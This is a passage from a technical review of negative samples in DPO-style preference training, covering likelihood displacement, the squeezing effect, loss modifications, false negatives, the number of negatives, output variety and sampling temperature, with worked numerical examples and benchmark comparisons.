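Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes", with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0, −1). Moving h two units in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. The new probabilities are about 0.53, 0.004 and 0.46. "No" is now 126 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss is lower, but the model outputs "Yes" nearly half the time. Real training also changes the token vectors, which this example ignores.

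For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the vectors h at every position in the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the negative. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A higher score predicts more displacement. When models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores ranging from the lowest to the highest, the chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability with the lowest-scoring pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so similar wording is a poor warning sign. A negative that is longer than the chosen response tends to raise the score, because the vectors h nearly always have positive dot products with one another.

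The most worrying result came from self-generated pairs. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses had been refusals, so the preferred and rejected responses in most pairs were similar, like "No" and "Never".

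Displacement is often harmless, because the probability may move to other good responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that displacement does less harm on chat tests than in mathematics, where few responses are correct.

### Pushing down what is already unlikely

A negative can also cause trouble by being too improbable. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the full account of the squeezing effect. A gradient step of size η that lowers the log probability of token k changes the logits as follows:

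- the logit of k falls by η(1 − pₖ);
- the logit of every other token i rises by ηpᵢ.

The most probable token therefore gets the largest rise. Suppose there are four tokens and η = 1:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down answer D, which was already unlikely, lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but raises A's by ten, with most of the increase coming from B and C. If B were the good answer, this update would make it less likely. Pushing down A, the most likely answer, raises the probability of all three others.

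DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which limits the squeeze. Where both pushes act on the same position, the ηpᵢ terms cancel, so the chosen token's logit rises by η, the negative token's falls by η, and the other logits don't change. The squeeze is therefore strongest after the two responses diverge, where the negative's tokens follow text that the chosen response doesn't contain. It can still affect the chosen response, because the same parameters produce the probabilities at every position.

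Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in small Pythia and Qwen models, which they trained with DPO on fixed pairs from existing datasets. They tracked the chosen responses, the negatives, paraphrases of both and several kinds of unrelated text. Nearly all of these became less probable, and the lost probability moved to the tokens that the model rated most likely. The total log probability of the most likely token at each position in the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A model with such a sharply peaked distribution is prone to repeating phrases.

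This gives self-generated negatives an advantage unrelated to their quality. They are probable under the model being trained when it generates them, while text from people or other models is often improbable. The advantage fades if the developer never refreshes the samples.

It also suggests an odd remedy for negatives from elsewhere, which is to raise their probability under the model before DPO. This makes them harder by that measure without changing their text. Ren and Sutherland did this by running SFT on both the chosen responses and the negatives, followed by ordinary DPO. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one given the usual SFT, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%.

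*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* warns against explaining a whole training run by what happens in a single update. It checks at each earlier stage whether the upward or the downward half of the DPO update was moving the model towards the finished model's responses. On prompts from another dataset, where the downward half matters most, that half first moved the model away from those responses and later towards them, while the upward half did the reverse.

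Moving away was not a sign of harm. Early in training, removing the part of DPO that makes negatives less likely lowered the win rate. Late in training, removing the part that makes chosen responses more likely also lowered it. Gradually shifting the emphasis from chosen responses to negatives raised the win rate for all the models tested. These experiments did not vary how hard the negatives were, but they show that negatives can be useful in DPO even though single updates squeeze probability. The squeezing effect is therefore a reason to avoid very improbable negatives, not all negatives.

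### Changing the pairs or the loss

Dropping the pairs that cause displacement can prevent it. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rate drop again. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, although it raised refusals less than filtering did.

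Cho and colleagues point out that, at common settings, the SFT loss pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so the model may drift far from the reference. DPOP, an alternative, adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model.

Their own method, BDPO, limits what the model can gain by suppressing the negative. It replaces the negative's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture:

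P_mix = λP + (1 − λ)P_ref

With λ at 0.5, P_mix can't fall below half of P_ref, even if the model stops producing the negative. Lowering the negative's probability can therefore add at most β log 2 to the margin, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1, and any further increase has to come from the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss never rises.

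| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scores highest in every column, but it beats plain DPO by at most 2.5 points, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Preventing displacement seems to improve these scores a little. It matters far more in cases like the refusals, where the lost probability moves to responses that do the opposite of what the developer wanted.

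*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the decline in chosen responses' probability to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, and adds a term to the loss that keeps the chosen responses' probability similar throughout DPO training. *ACPO* (2026) finds the same decline in models that handle images as well as text. Under DPO, the chosen response's reward rose briefly and then dropped, especially after 1,000 steps. ACPO's asymmetric loss acts mostly on the negative response, so the chosen response stays fairly steady.

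*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) attributes displacement to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let t be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, and f(t) the penalty. The paper proves that a method can resist displacement only if f is lowest at t ≥ 1, but it does not prove that meeting this condition is enough. Standard DPO fails the condition because its penalty, f(t) = t log t, is lowest at t ≈ 0.37. In tests mainly on one model and one dataset, the paper's replacement, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks.

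### What false negatives do to the argument

None of these losses detects whether a negative is actually bad. If training on a true negative improves the model by b on average and training on a false one harms it by c, a source of negatives helps only while the share of false ones is below b / (b + c). If c is three times b, the limit is a quarter. Harder negatives may raise b, but they also tend to raise the share of false ones, so making them harder eventually stops helping.

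A reward model doesn't remove the problem, because its scores contain errors. Suppose half the variance in its scores for one prompt is noise, true quality and noise are both normally distributed, and the chosen response scores μ + 2σ. A negative that scores μ + σ is then the better response 24% of the time. This falls to 8% at μ, 2% at μ − σ and 0.2% at μ − 2σ. Xiao and colleagues' results for the same pairs were 35.2, 46.8, 48.4 and 50.7, so the steep drop, from μ to μ + σ, comes where ranking errors would become common.

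Ranking errors probably don't explain the whole drop, though. About a fifth of the pairs Geng and colleagues trained on were ranked the wrong way round, according to GPT-4o, and this did no visible harm. Pairs of nearly equal responses also give the model less to learn, even when they are ranked correctly.

Errors spread evenly over the data may do little damage because correct pairs outnumber them everywhere, but the false negatives among unchecked self-generated samples cluster on the prompts that the model handles best. Picking the most probable samples makes this worse, since the model's most probable answer to an easy problem is usually right. In an extreme case, the refusal experiment aimed to teach refusal, but most of its negatives were themselves refusals.

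The trade-off largely disappears when answers can be checked. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each mathematics problem from a Mistral-7B model after SFT, and paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one. DPO on these pairs raised the model's accuracy from 76.8% to 79.9% on GSM8K and from 23.3% to 25.0% on MATH. A problem that the model always solves yields no pair, whereas SPIN and DFT would still use a correct answer to that problem as a negative.

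## Whether more samples from one model add variety

A developer who can't check a model's samples can still draw more of them. Some may be useful negatives even if others aren't, and several together might cover more of the model's errors. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this idea. Its premise is that good responses to a prompt resemble one another much more than bad ones do. For instance, every good answer to a sum reaches the same total, but a wrong answer can contain any error.

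The method, Self-Contrast, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on good responses with SFT.
2. Sample 32 or 64 responses to each prompt from the resulting model, at T = 1.
3. Compare each sample with the chosen response using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors, and discard the most similar samples.
4. Draw several negatives from the rest, pair each one with the same chosen response, and run DPO once.

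### What the theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about noise. Each response in a training pair contributes a gradient, and training would ideally follow the average gradient over an unlimited supply of pairs. A finite sample only estimates that average. Let σ₁² be the variance of the gradients from good responses and σ₂² the variance of those from bad ones, and suppose that the two are uncorrelated. The variance of the estimate is then

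l separate pairs: (σ₁² + σ₂²) / l

one good response with m bad ones: σ₁² + σ₂² / m

If good responses are alike, σ₁ is small, and extra negatives remove most of the error. With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 3, five pairs give a variance of 2, and so does one good response with nine negatives. With only one good response, the variance can't fall below σ₁², however many negatives we add. In this example that limit is 1, the same variance that ten pairs give.

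The second formula holds only if the negatives are independent, so sixteen samples for one prompt must differ as much as samples for sixteen different prompts. That is unlikely, because they all answer the same question and come from one model with its own tendencies. Suppose half of σ₂² is common to all the samples for a prompt. Extra samples can't average that half away, so the variance stays above 5.5, and one good response with any number of negatives reduces variance less than two pairs do.

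The theorem's full formula also includes a correlation ρ between good and bad gradients. At ρ = 0.5 in the same example, sixteen negatives give a variance of about −1.4, which is impossible. Sixteen negatives can't all be that strongly correlated with one good response and still be independent of one another. Liu and colleagues don't estimate any of these variances, so the theorem describes how extra negatives could help but doesn't show that they do.

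### A filter based on similarity

The filter also assumes that good responses are alike. A sample that resembles the chosen response is then probably good too, so discarding it should remove false negatives. Liu and colleagues kept the least similar quarter of the samples on two general datasets, UltraChat and Nectar. They kept the least similar three quarters on HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues that people ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness.

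The premise fails when good answers can take many forms or when a bad answer closely resembles a good one. In the earlier example with 9.11 and 9.9, the wrong answer that differs from the chosen response only in its last number would probably be among the first removed, while a correct answer in quite different words would be more likely to be kept.

Liu and colleagues used a reward model to check how many supposed negatives were really worse than the chosen response. Without the filter, many were not. As a rough indication of how common these false negatives were, the model's responses to HH-RLHF test prompts beat the dataset's chosen responses 40% of the time before contrastive training. The share of false negatives fell steadily as the filter became stricter.

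When the filter kept too small a fraction of the responses, the negatives were more reliably bad but the trained model got worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the least similar responses are often off topic or too easy to tell apart from the chosen one, which agrees with the evidence against using the worst samples. Choosing a random sample that a reward model had scored below the chosen response worked better than filtering by similarity, but Self-Contrast was meant to avoid needing a reward model.

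### One, eight and sixteen negatives

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B. They enlarged the batch in proportion to the number of negatives, so that each update covered about the same number of prompts. The last column shows how often the reward model preferred the trained model's response over the dataset's chosen one.

| Training | MT-Bench, Nectar | MT-Bench, UltraChat | Six benchmarks, Nectar | Win rate, HH-RLHF |
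|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.78 | 5.90 | 61.2 | 40.02 |
| DPO on labelled pairs | 7.22 | 6.64 | 63.2 | 80.74 |
| SPIN, one round | 7.06 | 6.55 | 63.3 | 78.53 |
| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 7.28 | 6.75 | 63.4 | 82.26 |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 7.39 | 6.88 | 64.0 | 83.72 |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 7.41 | 6.87 | 63.3 | 85.45 |

In this comparison, SPIN used one random sample per prompt, so it differs from Self-Contrast with one negative only in having no filter. The filter added 0.22 points on MT-Bench with Nectar and 0.20 with UltraChat. Going from one negative to sixteen added another 0.13 with Nectar and 0.12 with UltraChat. Using the filter to choose one negative therefore helped more than adding fifteen others. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the differences between eight and sixteen negatives are negligible. On the six benchmarks, sixteen negatives did no better than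 one.

HH-RLHF is the exception, because the win rate was still rising at sixteen negatives. It rose 3.2 points from one negative to sixteen, which is about three standard errors with 2,600 test dialogues. This is the best evidence in the paper that the number of negatives matters, although it depends on a single reward model's scores.

Liu and colleagues also compared extra negatives with extra labelled data, and found that Self-Contrast was competitive on MT-Bench with DPO trained on three times as many labelled pairs. Each further negative helped less, which they take as a sign of the ceiling in their theorem. Correlated negatives would produce a curve of the same shape with a lower ceiling.

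### Newer tests with fewer samples

Guo and colleagues varied the number of negatives for DFT and several other losses. All the negatives were self-generated by the pretrained Mistral-7B. One of these losses, KTO, classifies each response separately as desirable or undesirable. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, and plain SFT scored 61.79.

| Method | 1 negative | 2 negatives | 4 negatives |
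|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 62.33 | 62.84 | 62.47 |
| DFT2 | 62.43 | 62.56 | 62.31 |
| SPIN | 57.41 | 57.80 | 57.42 |
| SimPO | 51.27 | 51.40 | 51.54 |
| SimPO with an added SFT loss | 60.07 | 60.13 | 59.60 |
| KTO | 60.06 | 59.53 | 59.30 |

The counts of one, two and four negatives are per update. DFT makes two passes over the data with new negatives in each, so the model trains on a total of two, four or eight different negatives per prompt. Four of the six methods did best with two per update. Using two negatives instead of one helped DFT most on AlpacaEval 2, the chat test, but scores there fell again with four.

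These differences are small. The standard errors given earlier for GSM8K and IFEval alone contribute an error of roughly 0.36 points to the average. The drops from two negatives to four also come from different tests. GSM8K accounts for nearly three quarters of DFT's drop, while DFT2 scored slightly higher on GSM8K and lost 2.4 points on IFEval. If the extra negatives did consistent harm, two such similar methods should lose points on the same tests.

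*SPACE* reports a larger effect, at least at first. It compares one, three and seven samples per chosen response over three rounds of training, again on Mistral-7B but with ten benchmarks. The last column gives the time for generation and training on eight H100 GPUs.

| Samples per chosen response | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 4.0 |
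| 3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 18.4 |

Using three samples instead of one raises the score by 1.07 points in the first round, but the difference is gone by the third. Two rounds with one sample take about eight hours and reach 51.48, while one round with three samples takes over eleven hours and reaches 51.25. For this method, drawing fresh samples from an improved model is therefore a better use of time than drawing more samples from the old one.

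There is also a trade-off between abilities that can't be seen in the averages. In the first round, the IFEval score rose from 26.96 with one sample to 36.05 with three, which accounts for about 85% of the gain in the average. In the second round, going from one sample to seven raised IFEval from 31.51 to 40.64 but lowered GSM8K from 45.41 to 41.32. The GSM8K deficit was about as large in the third round, so the models differed there even though their averages were equal.

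Some of this may not come from variety, because the number of samples also changes the SPACE loss. With μ generated responses for each real one, the SPACE classifier initially gives any response a probability of 1/(1 + μ) of being real. The upward push on the real response therefore starts with a weight of μ/(1 + μ), which is 0.5 for one sample, 0.75 for three and 0.875 for seven. The paper doesn't include a run with one sample and the heavier weights, which would separate the two effects.

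### Longer lists and older responses

The gains from extra samples look steadier in LARPO, which ranks a list of the model's own responses with a reward model. Jin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with lists of four, six, eight and ten responses. Results on AlpacaEval 2 improved with each increase, but by less each time. Jin and colleagues suggest that a longer list contains more hard negatives.

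The best response in a longer list is also better on average, and LARPO uses it as the chosen response. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of four responses averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of ten averages 1.54. The remaining responses, which serve as negatives, average 0.34 below the mean with four samples and 0.17 below with ten. The quality of the chosen response has a large effect on AlpacaEval 2 scores, so the better chosen response could explain the whole improvement.

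The same problem affects Jin and colleagues' comparison of losses, because they picked the chosen response from four samples in the contrastive runs and from two in the DPO runs. The contrastive loss, which used three negatives, beat ordinary DPO by about two points on AlpacaEval 2 for each of two models, and they attribute this gain to the extra negatives.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether responses from earlier rounds help. They ran three rounds of DPO on Gemma2-2B-it, a small chat model, with two new responses per prompt in each round. They used the best and worst responses available as the training pair.

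| Responses available | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 48.38 | 47.03 |
| Current round | 66.56 | 55.06 |
| Current and previous round | 70.92 | 55.62 |
| All rounds so far | 72.50 | 56.02 |

Keeping all the samples raised the raw win rate by almost six points but the length-corrected win rate by only one, so most of the gain probably came from longer replies. By the third round, the chosen response was also the best of six instead of the best of two. The experiment by Alami and colleagues is better evidence for keeping old samples, because its chosen responses came from the dataset and stayed the same.

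### Repeated errors, overfitting and noise

When the chosen response stays fixed, most of the benefit comes from the first few negatives, possibly because later ones mostly repeat the same mistakes. Suppose a model's bad answers to a problem make mistake A 70% of the time, mistake B 20% and mistake C 10%. One sample contains one mistake, while two samples contain 1.46 different mistakes on average, four contain 1.93, eight contain 2.40 and sixteen contain 2.79.

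Repetition among samples can stop additional negatives from improving performance, but it doesn't make performance decline. Guo and colleagues suspect that DFT's decline at four negatives comes from overfitting, and expect larger datasets to support more negatives. Consistent with this, four negatives worked better than two on MetaMathQA, which has 395,000 examples compared with UltraFeedback's 61,000. However, the two datasets also differ in subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

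It is also unclear why extra negatives should cause overfitting. DFT averages over the negatives in each update, so adding more spreads the downward push over more texts instead of increasing it, and eight texts should be harder to memorise than four. Noise is the simpler explanation for the decline because the drops are scattered across benchmarks, though it can't explain SPACE's nine-point gain on IFEval.

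A direct test would keep the number of negatives at four and compare random samples with samples selected to make different mistakes. If repetition limits the gains, the selected samples should do better. None of these papers reports such a test or measures how much the negatives for one prompt differ from one another. Self-Contrast requires only that the negatives not be identical.

### Measuring variety

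The number of samples is an upper limit on variety, but the actual variety can be far lower. The simplest measures of variety count words. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted the different words in a set of responses and also compressed the set. Repetitive text compresses well, so a low ratio of compressed size to original size means little variety.

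Another measure is entropy, the average of −log P(y | x) over the model's own responses. It is zero if the model always writes the same text and grows as the probability spreads over more texts. Neither word counts nor entropy shows whether two responses make the same mistake in different words. Embedding vectors are better for this because they reflect meaning, but a right answer and a wrong one that differs by a single digit may have similar vectors. In mathematics, a developer can count the different wrong answers.

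For negatives, the most relevant quantity is how much the gradients from different samples for one prompt differ in direction, which the Self-Contrast theorem takes for granted.

Even simple counts can mislead when the sets differ in size. Lanchantin and colleagues asked models 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. They measured variety as the number of different names divided by the number of correctly formatted outputs. The last column below converts this share back into a count of different names.

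| Model | Outputs in correct format | Different names, as a share | Different names, approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.5% | 30.5% | 1,390 |
| The same after DPO | 99.3% | 23.0% | 2,280 |
| The same after online DPO | 100.0% | 11.6% | 1,160 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 2.6% | 255 |

After DPO, the reported share of distinct names fell, but the model produced many more distinct names than before. Neither comparison is fair, because the original model had fewer than half as many valid outputs, and the share of new names falls as a list grows. Comparing equal numbers of valid outputs from each model would show whether DPO reduced variety.

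A clearer case is online DPO, which draws fresh samples from the model throughout training, whereas ordinary DPO uses samples from the starting model. After online DPO, the model produced more than twice as many valid outputs as the original model, but fewer different names.

### How tuning narrows a model's output

Lanchantin and colleagues explain the narrowing by the goal of preference training. The ideal model for a reward R has the form

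P(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) × exp( R(y) / β )

Two responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, so the one that was more common stays more common. A small difference in reward can change this ratio a lot. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies it by about 7.4.

The formula doesn't explain the result for names, because every output in the correct format had the same reward. Feedback is a more likely cause. Common names appear more often among the chosen responses, so training makes them even more common in the next samples. The original Llama model already strongly favored some names, and named more than one person in ten Astrid.

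These tests started with a model already trained for chat. Lanchantin and colleagues rely on previous studies for the earlier step from a pretrained model to a chat model, and many of those studies found that training on human preferences substantially reduces variety. If so, extra samples should help DFT, which draws its negatives from a pretrained model, more than they help methods that sample from a tuned one. The results so far don't show this, since DFT gained little from using more than two negatives per update, but the comparison is weak because the methods also differ in loss and data.

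Narrowing might also explain why SPACE's advantage from extra samples disappeared by the third round. Each round draws its samples from a more heavily trained model, and those samples may be more alike. But the run with one sample also had more room to improve, and the paper didn't measure the variety of the samples in any round.

Fine-tuning does not necessarily reduce the number of problems a model can solve when it is sampled many times. Jin and colleagues measured how often at least one of N sampled answers to a GSM8K problem was correct. With 100 samples, the figure for a Mistral-7B model was 94.8% before fine-tuning, 97.4% after SFT and 98.3% after DPO. On the harder MATH problems, it rose from 40.4% to 67.8% after SFT and 68.5% after DPO. This measure only records whether a correct answer appears, so the model's wrong answers could still have become more alike.

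The choice of training pairs can reverse the narrowing. Lanchantin and colleagues propose DivPO, which samples a pool of responses and sorts them by reward. It takes the rarest of the good responses as the chosen one and the most common of the bad ones as the negative. In the test with names, all valid outputs were equally good, so most pairs set a rare valid output against one that was negative only because the model produced it too often. The trained model produced about 4,900 different names from nearly 9,900 valid outputs, roughly twice as many as after ordinary DPO, and its average quality score fell only from 0.142 to 0.139.

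## How sampling temperature changes the bad responses

The easiest way to get more varied samples is to raise the sampling temperature, T. The added variety comes only from the model picking low-probability tokens more often, so each sample is less probable and, by that measure, an easier negative. A lower T gives more probable samples that repeat one another.

### Likelier samples or more varied ones

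Suppose a response has 20 tokens, and at each position the model chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, regardless of the earlier tokens. The log probabilities in the table are those the model assigns at T = 1.

| T | Probability of top token | Other tokens per response | Log probability per token | Chance that two samples are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 0.3 | −0.38 | 51% |
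| 0.5 | 91% | 1.9 | −0.49 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 3.7 | −0.63 | 0.05% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 6.0 | −0.80 | 0.0004% |

With four samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.3, all four are identical for about a quarter of the prompts. At a temperature of 1, samples almost never repeat, but a typical sample contains six tokens that were not the most likely choice.

Two longer responses are rarely identical. With 200 such tokens, two samples at T = 0.3 are identical in about one of 770 pairs, but they still match at about 193 token positions on average. In real text, an early difference changes what follows, though the two responses may still make the same mistake.

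The main danger above T = 1 is that the model produces nonsense. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and the other 1% is spread evenly over 32,000 tokens that make no sense in the context. The senseless tokens' total probability rises to 4% at T = 1.1, 11% at T = 1.2 and 42% at T = 1.4. Real models don't spread the remainder so evenly, so the effect sets in more slowly, but a few stray tokens can derail a whole response. Top-k sampling, which considers only the k most probable tokens at each step, largely prevents this. With k = 50, the senseless tokens here get only 0.1% at T = 1.4. Two experiments with the same T can therefore produce very different text if only one of them cuts off unlikely tokens.

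### Temperature in the formula for the ideal model

The formula for DPO's ideal model from Pan and colleagues shows what these differences could do to training. If temperature acted on whole responses, negatives sampled from the reference model would have probabilities proportional to P_ref^(1/T), and the ideal model would be

P(y | x) ∝ P_chosen(y | x)^(1/β) × P_ref(y | x)^(1 − 1/(βT))

The table applies this at β = 1 to the earlier example with responses A, B and C. At T = 1, the negatives match the reference model and the ideal model matches the chosen responses.

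| T | Negatives (A, B, C) | Ideal model (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11, 0.66, 0.24 | 0.76, 0.15, 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.26, 0.42, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 |

Negatives sampled at T = 0.5 penalise B most, because the model writes it most often, and leave its probability at half its share of the chosen responses. Negatives sampled at T = 2 leave B's probability above that share. As T approaches zero, A gets nearly all the probability. A is the best response in this example, but it would get nearly all the probability even if it were rare among the chosen responses, because the reference model is least likely to write it. Negatives sampled at very low temperatures therefore favour unusual responses as well as good ones.

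The chosen and rejected responses in a pair can differ only in sampling temperature. Like *Differential Information*, *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) assumes that the chosen responses come from the reference model. Under that assumption, with β = 1, training on negatives sampled at T = 2 produces a model that matches the reference model at T = 0.67, while negatives sampled at T = 0.5 produce one that gives all responses equal probability. The higher the temperature of the negatives, the more the trained model favors responses that were already likely under the reference model.

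The discussion so far applies temperature to whole responses, but software applies it one token at a time, and the results can differ. Suppose 60% of a model's responses open with "Well" and continue in ten equally likely ways, while 40% open with "No" and always continue the same way. The "No" response is the most likely single response. Applying T = 0.5 to whole responses would raise its share from 40% to 82%, but applying it token by token lowers the share to 31%, and greedy decoding never produces it. Training on negatives sampled at low T therefore lowers the probability of responses the model reaches by choosing likely tokens at each step, which need not include its most probable response.

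### Four temperatures in DFT

Guo and colleagues tested DFT with negatives sampled at four temperatures and averaged the scores over the seven benchmarks from their main test on Mistral-7B.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT, no negatives | 61.79 |
| DFT, T = 0 | 62.15 |
| DFT, T = 0.3 | 62.37 |
| DFT, T = 0.7 | 62.84 |
| DFT, T = 1.0 | 62.69 |

The most surprising result is at T = 0, where DFT scored 0.36 points higher than SFT even though its four negatives for each prompt were identical.

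Whether that gain is real depends on the sampling error. A score of p on a test of n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half. The seven benchmarks also include HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a scene; WinoGrande, where it identifies what an ambiguous word refers to; and ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions.

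| Benchmark | Questions | Largest standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 1.7 |
| IFEval | 541 | 2.1 |

The average has a standard error of about half a point, calculated by squaring these errors, adding them, taking the square root and dividing by seven. The difference between two runs has a somewhat smaller standard error than it would if their errors were independent, because both models answer the same questions. If exactly one model is right on 10% of questions, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.34 points; at 20%, it is about 0.48 points. Neither figure includes random variation in training, such as the order of the examples.

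By this measure, DFT's lead over SFT is two to three standard errors at T = 0.7 and about one at T = 0. The 0.15-point difference between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0 is too small to distinguish from noise. The 0.69-point difference between T = 0.7 and T = 0 is one and a half to two standard errors, but 0.7 is the best of four settings, and picking the best after seeing the results exaggerates its lead. All four runs beat SFT, but this is weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be, because they share one SFT score. If that score was low by chance, all four leads are inflated.

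The results show that DFT is not very sensitive to temperature between 0 and 1. They are not enough to establish whether 0.7 is the best setting or whether a greedy negative is better than none. A greedy negative doesn't seem to help more than an ordinary sample, since DFT scored 62.33 with one negative per update at T = 0.7, slightly more than with the greedy text. Greedy negatives should be among the hardest by probability, but there is no sign that their difficulty made up for the lost variety.

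### Importance weights that ignore the temperature

Guo and colleagues sample at T = 0.7 with top-k at 50, but DFT's importance weights divide by the base model's probability at T = 1 with no tokens cut off, so the weights don't account for how the samples were drawn.

The mismatch can be large. In the example with 20 tokens, the text made up entirely of top tokens has a probability of 0.0008 at T = 1 and 0.016 at T = 0.7, so at T = 0.7 it gets about 20 times too much weight in total. Top-k sampling also breaks the condition that the sampler must be able to produce every text. Greedy decoding (T = 0) breaks it completely, and the average no longer estimates the sum over all texts.

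We can work out the direction of the error for one position in that example at the start of training, leaving aside the adversarial system message. The negatives change each token's logit in proportion to its plain probability minus its share of the samples:

| T | Token at 0.7 | Token at 0.2 | Token at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | −0.11 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

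The changes cancel on average at T = 1, but at lower temperatures they steadily lower the probability of the model's most likely token. This effect is not intended in the derivation, and it could be a source of DFT's gain over SFT.

The temperature test is weak evidence against that explanation. DFT scored nearly as well at T = 1.0, where most of the mismatch is gone, as it did at T = 0.7. Its gain was smallest at T = 0, where the unintended push is strongest.

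Correct weights might not work better in practice. For 200-token responses sampled at T = 0.7, as in the example, the correct weight typically varies by a factor of about 33 in either direction. With two negatives per update, one of them would often receive nearly all the weight, and the running estimate would have to handle large swings. DFT2 doesn't use these weights, so it doesn't have this mismatch.

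### When both responses come from one pool

Jin and colleagues found a much narrower range of useful temperatures. They ran three rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma2-2B-it, using the models' own responses, and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Lowering the temperature improved the trained model until it reached about 1 for Mistral and 0.9 for Gemma, and lowering it further made the results worse. They attribute the improvement to harder negatives and the decline to repetition, because repeated samples at low temperatures were largely identical.

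DFT, by contrast, scored above SFT even with greedy negatives. The results probably differ because the chosen responses come from different sources. DFT takes the chosen response from a dataset, so it differs from the negatives even when they are all the same. In Jin and colleagues' temperature test, both responses come from one pool of samples, and a low temperature makes them similar. The model learns nothing from a pair of identical responses, and when the two are nearly identical, small errors in the reward model's scores may decide which one becomes the negative.

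Another experiment by Jin and colleagues supports this explanation. In their test of difficulty on GSM8K, T = 0.7 gave better negatives than T = 1. Each pair in that test contained a correct and an incorrect answer, so the two responses could not be identical.

Drawing chosen and negative responses from one pool also makes the effect of temperature on negatives hard to isolate, because a lower T changes the chosen responses too and, at moderate temperatures, may improve them. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, chosen responses affected AlpacaEval 2 results much more than negatives did, so harder negatives may not explain all of the improvement above the threshold.

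The threshold also depends on the setup. For LARPO's main runs, Jin and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and chose 0.8 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, below the level at which the temperature study had found harm. Those runs drew ten responses per prompt. If the temperature study drew two, as their other DPO experiments did, the number of responses could explain the difference. With normally distributed rewards, the better of two responses scores 1.1 standard deviations above the other on average, while the best of ten scores 2.6 standard deviations above the average of the bottom three. A larger pool can therefore contain clearly different responses even when a lower temperature has reduced the spread.

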